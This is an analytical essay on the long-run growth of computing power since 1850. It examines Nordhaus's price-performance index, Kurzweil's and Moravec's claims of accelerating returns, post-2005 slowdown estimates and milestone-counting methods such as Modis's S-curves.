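The Burroughs Model 9, an adding machine of 1905, cost $359, or about $5,630 in 1996 prices. A fifth of that, charged each year, is $1,126, or 56 cents an hour. Figures in Nordhaus's appendix imply operating costs of about $2.66 an hour, for a total of $3.22. A clerk without a machine cost about $2.17 an hour. The Burroughs made calculation 6.7 times as fast but cut its cost only by a factor of 4.5, because the business still had to pay an operator.

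The machine itself accounted for 18% of the cost of calculating on the Burroughs and 96% on the ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1946. So an error in the assumed interest rate or hours of use would affect the ENIAC's estimated cost much more. Nordhaus argues that errors of 10% or 20% hardly matter when costs have changed by so much, and he is surely right for the period as a whole.

Cost per calculation is not the same thing as the price of a computer. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, of which the processor accounted for $218. The rest went on the disk drives, ports, software, case and assembly. Partly for this reason, the official United States price index for personal computers fell by 28.6% a year from 1990 to 2004, while Nordhaus's price of computing power fell by 57.5% a year from 1990 to 2002. (His figure is a logarithmic rate.)

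### Clerks, cards and an abacus

Reliable measurements of early machines are scarce, and some of the best known come from people selling the machines. In 1909 the Burroughs Adding Machine Company reported in its book *A Better Day's Work* that a clerk took nine minutes to list and add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a Burroughs machine, a sixfold difference. But the company chose a task that suited its machine, which printed the list as it added.

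Herman Hollerith's tabulator averaged 0.53 cards a second in its government test of 1889. For each card, the operator pressed down a grid of metal pins, and the pins that passed through holes completed electrical circuits that advanced the counters. A card had 288 places for holes, so Nordhaus gives the machine a word length of 288 bits. In his 2002 figures, it is almost ten times as powerful as a clerk. That number averages two very different abilities, since the tabulator was far faster than any rival at counting people by category but couldn't multiply at all.

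Nordhaus also used a 1946 contest in Tokyo between the United States Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan and an abacus champion from the Ministry of Postal Administration. Adding 50 numbers of three to six digits each took the abacus champion 75 seconds on average and the calculator operator 120. The two were about equal at multiplication and division, and the abacus champion won four of the five contests.

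Adding the same 50 numbers by hand, at seven seconds an addition, would take nearly six minutes, so a champion's abacus is about 4.5 times as powerful as hand calculation. Ordinary users gained much less. Nordhaus estimates from the requirements of Japanese licensing examinations in the 1950s that someone with the lowest grade of licence was only about 10% faster than a person with a pencil. An abacus's computing power therefore depends largely on who is using it, and the same was true of every machine that needed an operator to enter each number.

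The 1946 Tokyo contest involved about as many digits as the 1909 Burroughs test. The Burroughs clerk took 90 seconds with the machine, and the army's expert in Tokyo took 120 seconds. A contest and an advertisement are not strictly comparable, but the times suggest that nearly four decades of improvements to calculators had done little to help people add up a column faster, probably because the operator's fingers set the limit.

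Even the machines that did exist were rare for most of the nineteenth century, as Nordhaus's estimates of production show.

| Period | Calculating machines produced |
|---|---|
| Up to 1800 | 53 |
| 1801–1850 | 57 |
| 1851–1860 | 50 |
| 1861–1870 | 170 |
| 1871–1880 | 370 |
| 1881–1890 | 821 |
| 1891–1900 | 6,700 |
| 1901–1910 | 120,000 |
| 1911–1920 | 780,000 |

These estimates add up to 330 machines by 1870. Yet the same article reports that Thomas de Colmar's workshop alone had produced 500 arithmometers by 1865, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Either way, people did nearly all the world's arithmetic by hand or on an abacus until late in the century. The arithmometer was also hard to use. Nordhaus tried a variant and gave up after an hour without completing an addition.

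Sales of calculating machines grew rapidly in the 1890s, after Dorr Felt and William Burroughs invented full-keyboard models using much of the typewriter's engineering. Even so, Nordhaus estimates that in 1900 the United States had only 0.001 units of machine computing power per hour worked, where one unit is what one person can do with a pencil. The figure reached about 1 by the mid-twentieth century and about a trillion by 2005.

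### How far computing power rose

Before the Second World War, the best machines calculated 10 to 100 times as fast as a person working by hand. The typical machine was nearer the bottom of that range.

| Period | Median computing power (by hand = 1) |
|---|---|
| Late nineteenth century | 6.5 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million |
| 1970–1979 | 75 million |
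| 1980–1989 | 150 million |
| 1990–1999 | 40 billion |
| 2000–2006 | 839 billion |

The medians describe the devices in Nordhaus's sample, which changes from decade to decade. The 1950s sample consists of large machines for governments and companies, while the 1980s sample includes home computers. The median rose only slightly between the 1970s and 1980s partly because cheaper, less powerful machines had entered the sample.

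The total gain since 1850 depends on what one measures. In Nordhaus's main results, computing power rose by a factor of about 2 trillion, calculations per inflation-adjusted dollar by about 7 trillion, and calculations for the price of an hour's labour by 73 trillion. The labour figure is about ten times the dollar figure because wages rose about tenfold relative to other prices. His summary gives a slightly different range, from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion.

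The cost figures start with a person doing one standard calculation a second, who needs 278 hours to do a million. At 1850 wages, those hours cost about $458 in 2006 prices. On the median machine of 2000 to 2006, a million calculations cost about one seven-billionth of a dollar.

The choice of machine matters even more than the choice of measure. The largest supercomputer of November 2006, IBM's Blue Gene/L, was about 53,000 times as powerful as the best personal computer in the sample. If the series ended with Blue Gene/L, computing power would have grown by a factor of about 100 quadrillion since 1850 instead of 2 trillion. Nordhaus discusses supercomputers separately and cautions that they are less versatile than personal computers and that their measured speeds probably reflect tuning to the test.

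### How far to trust the figures

The evidence is weakest before 1945. With his research assistant Eric Weese, Nordhaus found performance data for 32 technologies from before 1940, but he considers both the performance and the price data reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates for a single early machine differ by up to a factor of three, which is a large uncertainty when the whole pre-war gain was a factor of 10 to 100, though trivial relative to the total gain of trillions.

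The notes that Nordhaus attached to the 2002 version show what lies behind some of the numbers:

- For the Harvard Mark I of 1944, one historian gives a cost of $200,000 and another gives $500,000. The project had begun with a ceiling of $100,000.
- The cost of EDSAC, a Cambridge computer of 1949, lay somewhere between £2,500 and $1 million. Nordhaus used Moravec's figure of $100,000 for lack of anything better.
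- The price of Konrad Zuse's Z1 of 1938 is what it cost to rebuild the machine in 1989.
- The staffing estimate for LEO II, a British business computer, rests on "almost no evidence, and should not be used".

Splicing could also have let the index drift over the decades, so Nordhaus tested it directly. His colleague Ray Fair had a 1.7 GHz Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds, and a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds. Nordhaus calculated from these times that the Dell was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a person working by hand. The spliced index gives 4.1 × 10¹¹, a difference of only about 15%.

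However, the published times do not quite reproduce the first number. The formula as printed gives about 1.5 × 10¹¹ with a 32-bit word and the 268 million bytes of memory that the 2002 appendix lists for a 1.7 GHz Dell. Even if that is the right figure, the index is off by less than a factor of three after a rise of hundreds of billions. The test covers only addition and multiplication on one machine, so it can't show whether the index is right for the years in between or for other kinds of work.

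Comparisons between modern test programs are less reassuring. Two tests of 30 personal computers in 1998 and 1999 ranked the machines in almost the same order, yet performance per dollar rose by 38% a year on one test and 24% on the other. From 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar rose by 62% a year on Nordhaus's index and 52% on WorldBench, a test built around ordinary office programs. These are logarithmic rates, so after ten years the two series differ by a factor of 2.7.

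AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* says the cost axis on a chart in the 2001 version seems to be mislabeled, because its values differ from other sources by about seven orders of magnitude. AI Impacts' *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018) includes a spreadsheet of the early data and notes that the discrepancy is still unexplained. A wrong unit would not affect growth rates, because it multiplies every point by the same factor, but it would invalidate comparisons of cost levels with other series.

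### Programs, logic and unbuilt machines

The index leaves out software, networks, reliability and size. It also doesn't count the ability to do tasks that older machines could not do at all, such as web browsing, which was unavailable at any price in 1900. Nordhaus therefore thinks the index understates progress.

The index also leaves out a machine's ability to follow a program, although the 2002 appendix has a column for it. Some machines needed an operator to enter every calculation, while others could read a list of commands and carry them out in order. A fully programmable computer could also repeat steps, choose between them based on its results, and keep its program in memory.

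Nordhaus classes the ENIAC of 1946 as a machine that followed a list of commands, and EDSAC as fully programmable. He estimates that the ENIAC was about 40,000 times as powerful as a person working by hand, and EDSAC about 42,000 times. The two machines are therefore almost level on an index of speed, although EDSAC had the basic design that nearly all later computers share.

Charles Babbage's engines are missing for a different reason: he never finished them. His Difference Engine was meant to produce mathematical tables using only addition. For example, the gaps between the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, each 2 more than the last. Adding 2 to 7 gives the next gap, 9, and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25. The machine would need only these two additions, and no multiplication, to get from one square to the next.

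The Analytical Engine, which Babbage conceived by 1834, would have added, subtracted, multiplied and divided in any order, under the control of punched cards (Swade, *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer*). It would have kept numbers in a "store" and worked on them in a "mill", much as modern computers separate memory from processor. Its next operation could also have depended on an earlier result. By Nordhaus's classification of the ENIAC, the design was more advanced in these respects than that machine, which was built more than a century later.

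The Science Museum in London built Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2, a design of the late 1840s, and the machine worked. Swade led the project. The engineers used modern manufacturing but kept to a precision that Babbage could have achieved. They also corrected several mistakes in his drawings, including a mechanism for carrying tens that could not have worked as drawn. Nordhaus's account in the 2007 article is wrong about the museum, the methods and the result. He writes that the British Museum tried in the 1990s to build the Difference Engine with early nineteenth-century technology, and that the machine failed to perform its tasks.

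The engine kept jamming after it went on display in June 1991, which may have started the story that it failed. On 29 November 1991 it completed its first full calculation, the first 100 values in a table of seventh powers, and Swade reported in 1993 that it had worked without error since. The museum added the printing mechanism in 2002, according to the Science Museum Group's *Babbage's Difference Engine No 2, 2002*. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* confirms that the completed machine works as Babbage intended.

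Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, read about Babbage's work and built three simpler difference engines. Nordhaus lists one under 1857, and by his figures it was about seven times as powerful as a clerk. The index therefore includes this engine, which could perform one fixed procedure, but not the design for a general-purpose computer from two decades earlier.

By 1869, the English economist William Stanley Jevons had another kind of machine, which looked like a small piano and drew logical conclusions from statements that the user entered on its keys. It worked by elimination. Three terms, A, B and C, give eight combinations of having or lacking each property. The statement "all A are B" rules out the two combinations that have A without B, and "all B are C" rules out the two that have B without C. The only remaining combination that has A also has C, so all A are C. Jevons's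 machine handled four terms, and so 16 combinations.

The logic machine did a small piece of reasoning that people had always done in their heads, which is closer to most people's idea of thinking than adding up a ledger is. But it could not add two numbers, so it has no score in an index based on addition time.

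## Testing the record for accelerating growth

Nordhaus's index of computing power rises about two trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, which averages 18% a year. The average can't show whether growth was steady, because a slow century followed by a fast half-century could produce the same total. To test for acceleration, we have to compare growth rates in different parts of the period.

### Lines, breaks and curves

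The usual first step is to plot the logarithm of the quantity against time. Constant percentage growth adds the same amount to the logarithm every year, so the plot is a straight line whose slope is the logarithmic growth rate. If growth speeds up, the plot bends upwards. The bend may be a corner, which marks a trend break, or a continuous curve.

These three invented histories all have the same total growth over four equal periods:

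| Pattern | Growth rate in each period (% a year) | Forecast for the next period |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 |
| One trend break | 5, 5, 35, 35 | 35 |
| Smooth acceleration | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 45 |

All three start and finish at the same level, so we need data from the middle to tell them apart. They also lead to very different forecasts.

The Chow test checks for a break at a chosen date. The analyst fits one straight line to the whole series and adds up the squared gaps between the line and the data. The analyst then fits separate lines before and after the date and adds up the squared gaps again. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement has to be bigger than chance would produce. The test statistic is

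F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/2] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 4)]

where S is the total from the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the totals from the two separate lines, and n is the number of machines. A large F is evidence against a single growth rate. An analyst who doesn't know when the break happened can try every year and keep the one that fits best. The threshold for F then has to be higher, because the best of many dates will look impressive even in random data.

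The Chow test would also reject constant growth if the data followed a smooth upward curve, because two lines fit a curve better than one. The test can therefore rule out constant growth without showing that growth changed at a particular moment.

A spline regression fits straight lines joined end to end, with the slope changing at dates the analyst chooses. Nordhaus used one variable for the calendar year and another that is zero through 1945, 1 in 1946, 2 in 1947 and so on. The second variable's coefficient is the change in slope at 1945. His two coefficients are −0.006 and −0.445, so after 1945 the logarithm of the cost of computing fell by 0.451 a year, which means price-performance grew by 45% a year.

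### The break in the 1940s

Nordhaus found that the most likely date for a break was 1944, although the data can't rule out neighbouring years. His spline, which has corners every ten years from 1945, gives these logarithmic growth rates for price-performance:

| Period | Growth (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | 115 |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 1.6 |
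| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 0.9 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8 | 1.1 |

Only the accelerations at 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear, each at more than six times its standard error. The slowdown at 1975 is borderline, at 1.9 times its standard error, and chance could easily explain the other changes. Nordhaus could not work out why progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s. His average for the whole period since 1945 is also 45% a year.

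The pre-war rate is less certain, but all the estimates are far below 45%. In his text, Nordhaus puts it at around 3% a year, a doubling time of 23 years. He cites the row of his results that runs from hand calculation to the late nineteenth century, but the rates in that row are 3.8% to 6.2%. The next row, which runs to 1900–1939, has rates of 1.1% to 2.4%, and the two rows together average about 3%. The spline's figure of 0.6% has a standard error of one percentage point, so it is consistent with anything from a slight decline to growth of about 2.6%.

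The 2002 version of the study is a useful check because it has fewer machines and its corners start in 1940. Nordhaus found that the cost of computing rose by 1.5% a year before 1940. In logarithmic terms, growth was then 51% a year in the 1940s, 46% in the 1950s, 26% in the 1960s, 25% in the 1970s, 53% in the 1980s and 59% from 1990 to 2001. The slow spell runs from 1960 to 1980 instead of 1975 to 1985, and the final period is the fastest. The wartime break therefore appears in both versions, but the timing of the fast and slow decades depends on the data and on where the analyst puts the corners.

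### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil sees continuous acceleration in the same history. He argues in his law of accelerating returns that evolutionary processes, including technology, use each advance to produce the next, so their power grows exponentially. Success also attracts more resources, so the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. Any one technology eventually reaches its limits, but he expects another to take over, as relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits each did after the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 census.

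Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines on a logarithmic scale and got an upward curve instead of a straight line. He reported that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

The appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), derives the curve from three assumptions:

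- Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to knowledge about how to build computers, W.
- Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V multiplied by N, the resources that people devote to computing.
- N grows exponentially.

If N were constant, knowledge would grow exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If N rises by 5% a year, that rate also rises by 5% a year, for example from 20% to 21%. The second exponential in this model therefore comes from people putting in more resources, and machines improving themselves alone would not produce it.

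Kurzweil fitted the following formula to the twentieth-century data, where S is calculations per second per $1,000:

log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

In 1900 the exponent is zero, so the logarithm is 6 − 11 = −5. A machine costing $1,000 would take 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day, to do one calculation. By 2000 the logarithm is 20.40 − 11 = 9.40, which corresponds to 2.5 billion calculations per second. The slope of the curve gives the doubling times.

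| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 |
| 2026 | 110 million billion | 0.9 |

Kurzweil's formula doesn't fit well with the derivation. The growth rate in the formula rises by only 1.2% a year, so according to the model, the resources devoted to computing should also have grown by 1.2% a year. Nordhaus reports that computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1% of the United States capital stock in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000, which means their share alone grew by 5.7% a year. If the model were right, progress should have accelerated much more sharply than it does in the formula. Diminishing returns may have offset most of the effect of the extra resources, but the model has no term for them.

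Kurzweil also considers equations that reach infinity at a finite date but rejects them because matter and energy appear to be finite. He prefers an equation with a network effect, dW/dt = W + W log W, which is almost the same as Ord's example of growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite.

### Checking the formula against hardware

Kurzweil estimated a human brain's computing capacity at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and the formula reaches that figure for $1,000 around 2023. In October 2022 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost $1,599 and could do about 83 trillion single-precision calculations per second. That is 5.2 × 10¹³ per $1,000, and the formula's value for that date is about 180 times as high.

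The gap then widened. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025 at $1,999, performed about 105 trillion calculations per second, so buyers still got 5.2 × 10¹³ per $1,000. The formula's value had risen to about 5 × 10¹⁶, roughly a thousand times as much. Nvidia also advertised 3,352 trillion operations per second for the card using very crude four-bit arithmetic. Even if those operations count as calculations, the card falls short of the formula by a factor of about 30. Adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two.

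Nordhaus made a forecast too, in 2002, assuming that computing power would keep growing at a constant rate of 80% a year. He expected a machine capable of 10¹⁵ calculations per second to cost about $2,000 by 2025. The RTX 5090 had almost exactly that price and about a tenth of that speed in single precision. His forecast was therefore too high by a factor of ten, compared with a factor of a thousand for the forecast that assumed acceleration.

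### Tuomi's objection

The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in 2002 that the popular versions of Moore's law had not held even for computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year, and a decade later he lowered the rate. Tuomi complained that people had since stretched the law to cover processor speed, the economics of computing and even social change. Nordhaus gives Moore's revised rate as a doubling every 18 months, while Kurzweil gives it as every 24.

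Kurzweil's defence, which he had already set out in 2001, is that transistor counts are only one contributor to progress. He prefers to measure speed per unit of cost, which also reflects better computer design, and he expected Moore's law to end by 2019. Nordhaus provides some support, finding that from 1982 to 2001 computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would predict. Kurzweil therefore has a good answer to the objection about transistors, but Nordhaus's finding does not show that the growth rate of computing power was rising smoothly.

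### The machines of 1900 to 1940

The case for smooth acceleration depends heavily on what happened before the Second World War. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, reports a thousandfold gain over manual methods from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980, and even faster growth after that. This looks like steady acceleration, because growth rises from 17% a year in the first period to 35% in the second, and the doubling time falls from four years to two.

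Nordhaus broadly agrees with Moravec and Kurzweil about the post-war decades, estimating growth of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980, or about 400,000-fold in total. But he finds a gain of perhaps tenfold from the skilled clerk to the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s, whereas Moravec estimates a thousandfold gain and Kurzweil's formula implies about 6,000-fold from 1900 to 1940. If the gain was tenfold, the record looks like a long slow period followed by a jump.

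Kurzweil's curve does not independently confirm Moravec's, because the list of sources for Kurzweil's chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, includes both Moravec's computer data and his 1988 book. Much of Nordhaus's data also came from Moravec, according to AI Impacts, but Nordhaus found that Moravec's figures had little documentation and that some were inaccurate, so he set about checking them against original sources.

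Counting wages differently does not seem to explain the disagreement. Moravec counts computing power per $1,000 of machine, while Nordhaus adds the operator's wages, which made up most of the cost of early calculation. But Nordhaus's 2002 appendix also lists the cost of the machines alone. On that measure, the Z3, which Konrad Zuse built in Germany in 1941, cost about 10% more per unit of computing power than an 1874 Odhner calculator, so leaving out wages does not produce anything like a thousandfold gain.

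The exact end date matters much more, as the speeds in the same appendix show.

| Machine | Year | Computing power (by hand = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Tabulator | 1907 | 54 |
| IBM Type 601 | 1933 | 38 |
| Zuse Z3 | 1941 | 69 |
| Atanasoff–Berry Computer | 1942 | 300 |
| Colossus | 1943 | 6,100 |

No machine in the appendix beat the tabulator of 1907 until the Z3 in 1941. Two years later Colossus, an electronic codebreaking machine, was almost 90 times as fast as the Z3. A history that ends in 1943 therefore includes a gain of several thousandfold, while one that ends in 1940 includes almost none after 1907. A smooth curve through these points would spread the wartime jump over the preceding decades.

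Moravec's choice of baseline explains a little more of the gap. He compares the machines of 1940 with manual methods, but the typical calculator of the late nineteenth century was already 6.5 times as fast as a clerk. A large gap remains, and errors in Moravec's early data probably account for much of it. Nordhaus's figures are also rough, but they deserve more weight because they are better documented.

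### Can the record tell a break from a curve?

Nordhaus tested a break against constant growth, but he didn't test it against a smooth curve. His median costs for ten periods, from hand calculation to 2000–2006, allow a rough comparison. (The published median for the 1950s, $76.40 per million units of computing power, should evidently be 76 cents, since his growth rates imply the lower figure.) Fitting several curves to the logarithms of these costs gives the following results:

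| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Factor of 180 |
| Double exponential with Kurzweil's 1.2% yearly rise in the growth rate | Factor of 21 |
| Parabola | Factor of 5.4 |
| Two straight lines meeting in 1945 | Factor of 3.3 |
| Double exponential with the best-fitting rise, about 3% a year | Factor of 2.6 |

Constant growth from 1850 fits very poorly. A double exponential that rises faster than Kurzweil's fits slightly better than a single break, even on Nordhaus's own figures, but with only ten points, the difference between errors of a factor of 2.6 and a factor of 3.3 means little. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* rejected constant exponential growth in all six of its series and could not reject growth with shortening doubling times. This result is similarly ambiguous, because a constant exponential would also fail if the trend had a break.

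The two curves differ more in the growth rates they imply. In the best-fitting double exponential, price-performance grows by 16% a year in 1945 and 96% in 2005. Nordhaus's spline gives 45% a year for the decade after 1945 and 61% for the last decade, with slower growth in between. If the double exponential had continued, price-performance would be doubling every four or five months in 2026. Data from the years after 2006 are therefore a much better test than further analysis of the old data.

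### Slower growth since 2005

Coyle and Hampton estimated the cost of computation from 2000 to 2022 with a spline whose slope changes at 2005 and 2015. They chose 2005 because Dennard scaling had ended around 2004. Until then, smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so chipmakers could fit more on a chip without using more electricity. Afterwards, heat limited processor speed, so manufacturers added more processing cores instead.

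Their published rates use base-10 logarithms, so one has to multiply them by 2.303 to compare them with Nordhaus's. Their 1.4% a year for ordinary processors after 2015, for example, is really 3.2%. The converted rates are:

| Period | Ordinary processors (% a year) | Doubling time (years) | Graphics processors (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 45 | 1.5 | – | – |
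| 2005–2015 | 21 | 3.4 | 33 (from 2006) | 2.1 |
| 2015–2022 | 3 | 21 | 19 | 3.7 |

Averaged over four tests, ordinary processors improved about as slowly after 2015 as calculators did before the war, but one test makes that average too pessimistic. On that test, which measures how fast a processor finishes a single task involving decimal numbers, the cost of computation rose by 14% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for AI and other heavy computing may have pushed up prices for chips that do this well, and that pandemic shortages may have made things worse. The other three tests show an average improvement of 9% a year, which is still far below the earlier rates.

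Improvement in graphics processors also slowed, though less. They can do many calculations at once, which suits machine learning, so buyers have moved towards them. How far this shift offsets the slowdown depends on their share of all computing, which nobody knows well. Coyle and Hampton tried three assumptions about that share and got overall growth of 4%, 14% and 19% a year after 2015.

In the mid-2010s, AI Impacts estimated that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century. It also estimated that growth had slowed over the last six to eight years, to a rate at which a tenfold gain would take 10 to 16 years.

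Genewein and colleagues' 2026 estimate is that a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, which is a logarithmic rate of 41%, or a doubling every 1.7 years. This is an average over six decades, so it is consistent with growth in individual decades that ranged from 74% a year to less than 20%. The average is also about right, since joining Nordhaus's rates from 1965 to Coyle and Hampton's up to 2022 gives 1.46 times a year with ordinary processors and 1.52 times with graphics processors.

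The estimated growth rate may be too high for recent years. It could also be too low, because Coyle and Hampton measured graphics processors at a fixed level of precision, while AI developers have gained extra speed by switching to lower-precision arithmetic. Counting those operations gives faster growth, but most of the older record includes no comparable gain from reduced precision.

### Which curve fits which period

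- **1850 to about 1940:** Slow, roughly constant growth fits best, at somewhere between 0.6% and 3% a year. The data are too poor to show whether the rate was changing.
- **The early 1940s:** A trend break fits better than gradual acceleration. Electronic machines outperformed their predecessors by factors of hundreds or thousands within a few years.
- **1945 to 1985:** Exponential growth fits, with a rate of about 40% a year that drifted downwards. Nothing in these four decades suggests acceleration.
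- **1985 to 2005:** Exponential growth fits again, but at a higher rate of 60% to 75% a year. Someone looking at the record in 2001, as Kurzweil did, had good reason to think that growth was speeding up.
- **Since 2005:** The growth rate has fallen, which is what the later part of an S-curve would look like. A temporary slowdown, as in the 1970s, would look the same so far.

A straight line fitted to the six post-war growth rates in Nordhaus's spline rises by about 4.5 percentage points a decade. With the two periods since 2005 included, the line falls by 1.3 points a decade using graphics processors, or by 3.3 points using ordinary processors.

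## Counting milestones

A list of milestones can include advances, such as Jevons's logic machine, that an index of calculating speed leaves out. Counting milestones means choosing the most important advances, dating them and seeing whether the gaps between them shrink. If the advances are about equally important, shrinking gaps mean that progress is speeding up.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber counts four breakthroughs in computing: Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator of 1623, Babbage's programmable design of 1834–40, the foundations of modern computing in 1931–41, and the World Wide Web in 1990. The gaps are roughly 210, 100 and 50 years. If they kept halving, the next breakthrough would have come by 2015, and infinitely many more would follow before about 2040.

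Schmidhuber left out the faster hardware developed in the decades before the Web because he considered it predictable. If we add the ENIAC (1946) and the microprocessor (1971), the gaps after 1936 are 10, 25 and 19 years, so they no longer halve.

### Kurzweil's chart of paradigm shifts

Kurzweil applied the method to all of history. He claims that major changes, which he calls paradigm shifts, took tens of thousands of years in the age of fire and the wheel, a century or two by AD 1000, and a few years by 2001. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he plotted events from 15 lists, beginning with the Big Bang. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event on the same list. Both axes are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line that falls towards the present.

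Some of that slope is unavoidable. If an event happened 100 years ago and the next one has also happened, the gap between them can't be more than 100 years, while the gap after an event from a billion years ago can be as long as a billion years. Recent gaps are therefore short whether or not history is speeding up.

Combining lists adds to the effect. Suppose a cosmologist lists ten events a billion years apart, an anthropologist ten events 400,000 years apart, and a historian ten events 500 years apart. The events within each list are evenly spaced, but the three lists together make a falling line on Kurzweil's axes because each author spread ten events over a different length of time.

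The real lists contain steady stretches like these. One from a 1991 symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles, has an entry every 100 million years from the first animals without backbones to the first flowering plants. A list of human ancestors has gaps of 100,000 to 1.1 million years, with no clear trend. The astronomer Carl Sagan's list has an entry every 400 or 500 years from the first Egyptian dynasties to the present.

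Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a one-year calendar, on which each second represents about 475 years. His milestones are regularly spaced apparently because he reported what happened in each second, so his list can't show whether recent history sped up.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumed that the rate doubles every decade. If the rate at the end of each decade is applied to the whole decade, the first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460 years.

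But the rate would rise gradually during each decade. Adding up the progress continuously gives

(10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

| Rate used for each decade | Progress from 2000 to 2100 | Time needed for a century of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at the start | 10,230 years | 34 years |
| Continuously rising rate | 14,800 years | 30 years |
| Rate at the end | 20,460 years | 25 years |

Kurzweil also said that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years, which matches the end-of-decade method exactly.

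These totals follow from the assumption, so they don't test it. If the rate doubled every 20 years instead, the continuous total would be about 900 years. The 25 years are now over, but nobody can say whether they brought a century of progress, because nobody can measure "a year of progress at the rate of 2000". Even if Kurzweil were right about the doubling, the rate would grow exponentially, at about 7% a year, not faster than exponentially as he claims.

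### Modis's S-curve

The data for Kurzweil's chart came from the physicist Theodore Modis. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined 13 lists containing 302 dates and grouped them into 28 milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so that

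complexity added = constant ÷ time to the next milestone

In Modis's calculation, a milestone followed by a 50-year gap adds twice as much complexity as one followed by a 100-year gap. He never measured complexity separately, so his complexity figures contain no information beyond the dates.

Modis fitted two curves to these figures, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its calendar year. On the exponential curve, each gap is 47% as long as the one before. After the Internet milestone, which he dated to 1995, the next four gaps would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years. Even an infinite series of gaps that shrink at this rate adds up to only about 25 years, so the curve is exponential in milestone number but hyperbolic in calendar time, and infinitely many milestones would arrive by about 2020. (Modis gave the date as 2026, apparently counting from 2000.)

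The other curve was the slope of an S-curve, which rises to a peak and then falls. On it, change was fastest around 1990, and the gaps between milestones grow longer after that. It fitted somewhat better, but both curves were consistent with the data. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise says that the milestones could be the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity.

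Modis preferred the S-curve from the start, partly because he found the alternative absurd. After Kurzweil used the lists to argue for a singularity, Modis rejected that reading in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), arguing that all natural growth eventually levels off. He also admitted that there were "too many uncertainties involved to take these fits seriously", which is a good reason to doubt his own curve as well as Kurzweil's.

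In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the exponential curve implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The S-curve implied that the next one would come in about 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis decided that AI had become a milestone in 2023. If so, the exponential's first forecast was about 15 years too early and the S-curve's was about 10 years too late.

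Modis then fitted the S-curve again to 14 milestones in human history and moved the next one to about 2050. These are the last eight in the table that Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, gives:

| Milestone | Approximate date | Years to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Classical thought, democracy | 536 BC | 1,121 |
| Zero and decimals | AD 585 | 928 |
| Renaissance, printing, scientific method | 1513 | 287 |
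| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1903 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 |
| AI, big data, social media | 2023 | – |

Modis concludes that the growth of complexity may be at its peak. But no gap between milestones in his full table is longer than the one before it, and all 13 points he fitted are on the rising side of the curve, so the decline he predicts comes entirely from his choice of curve.

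The pattern also depends on how he grouped the milestones. If he had listed social media separately, at about 2006, the last two gaps would have been 11 and 17 years. Someone could then say either that the slowdown had begun or that a milestone had arrived almost when the exponential implied it would.

### Huebner's count of innovations per person

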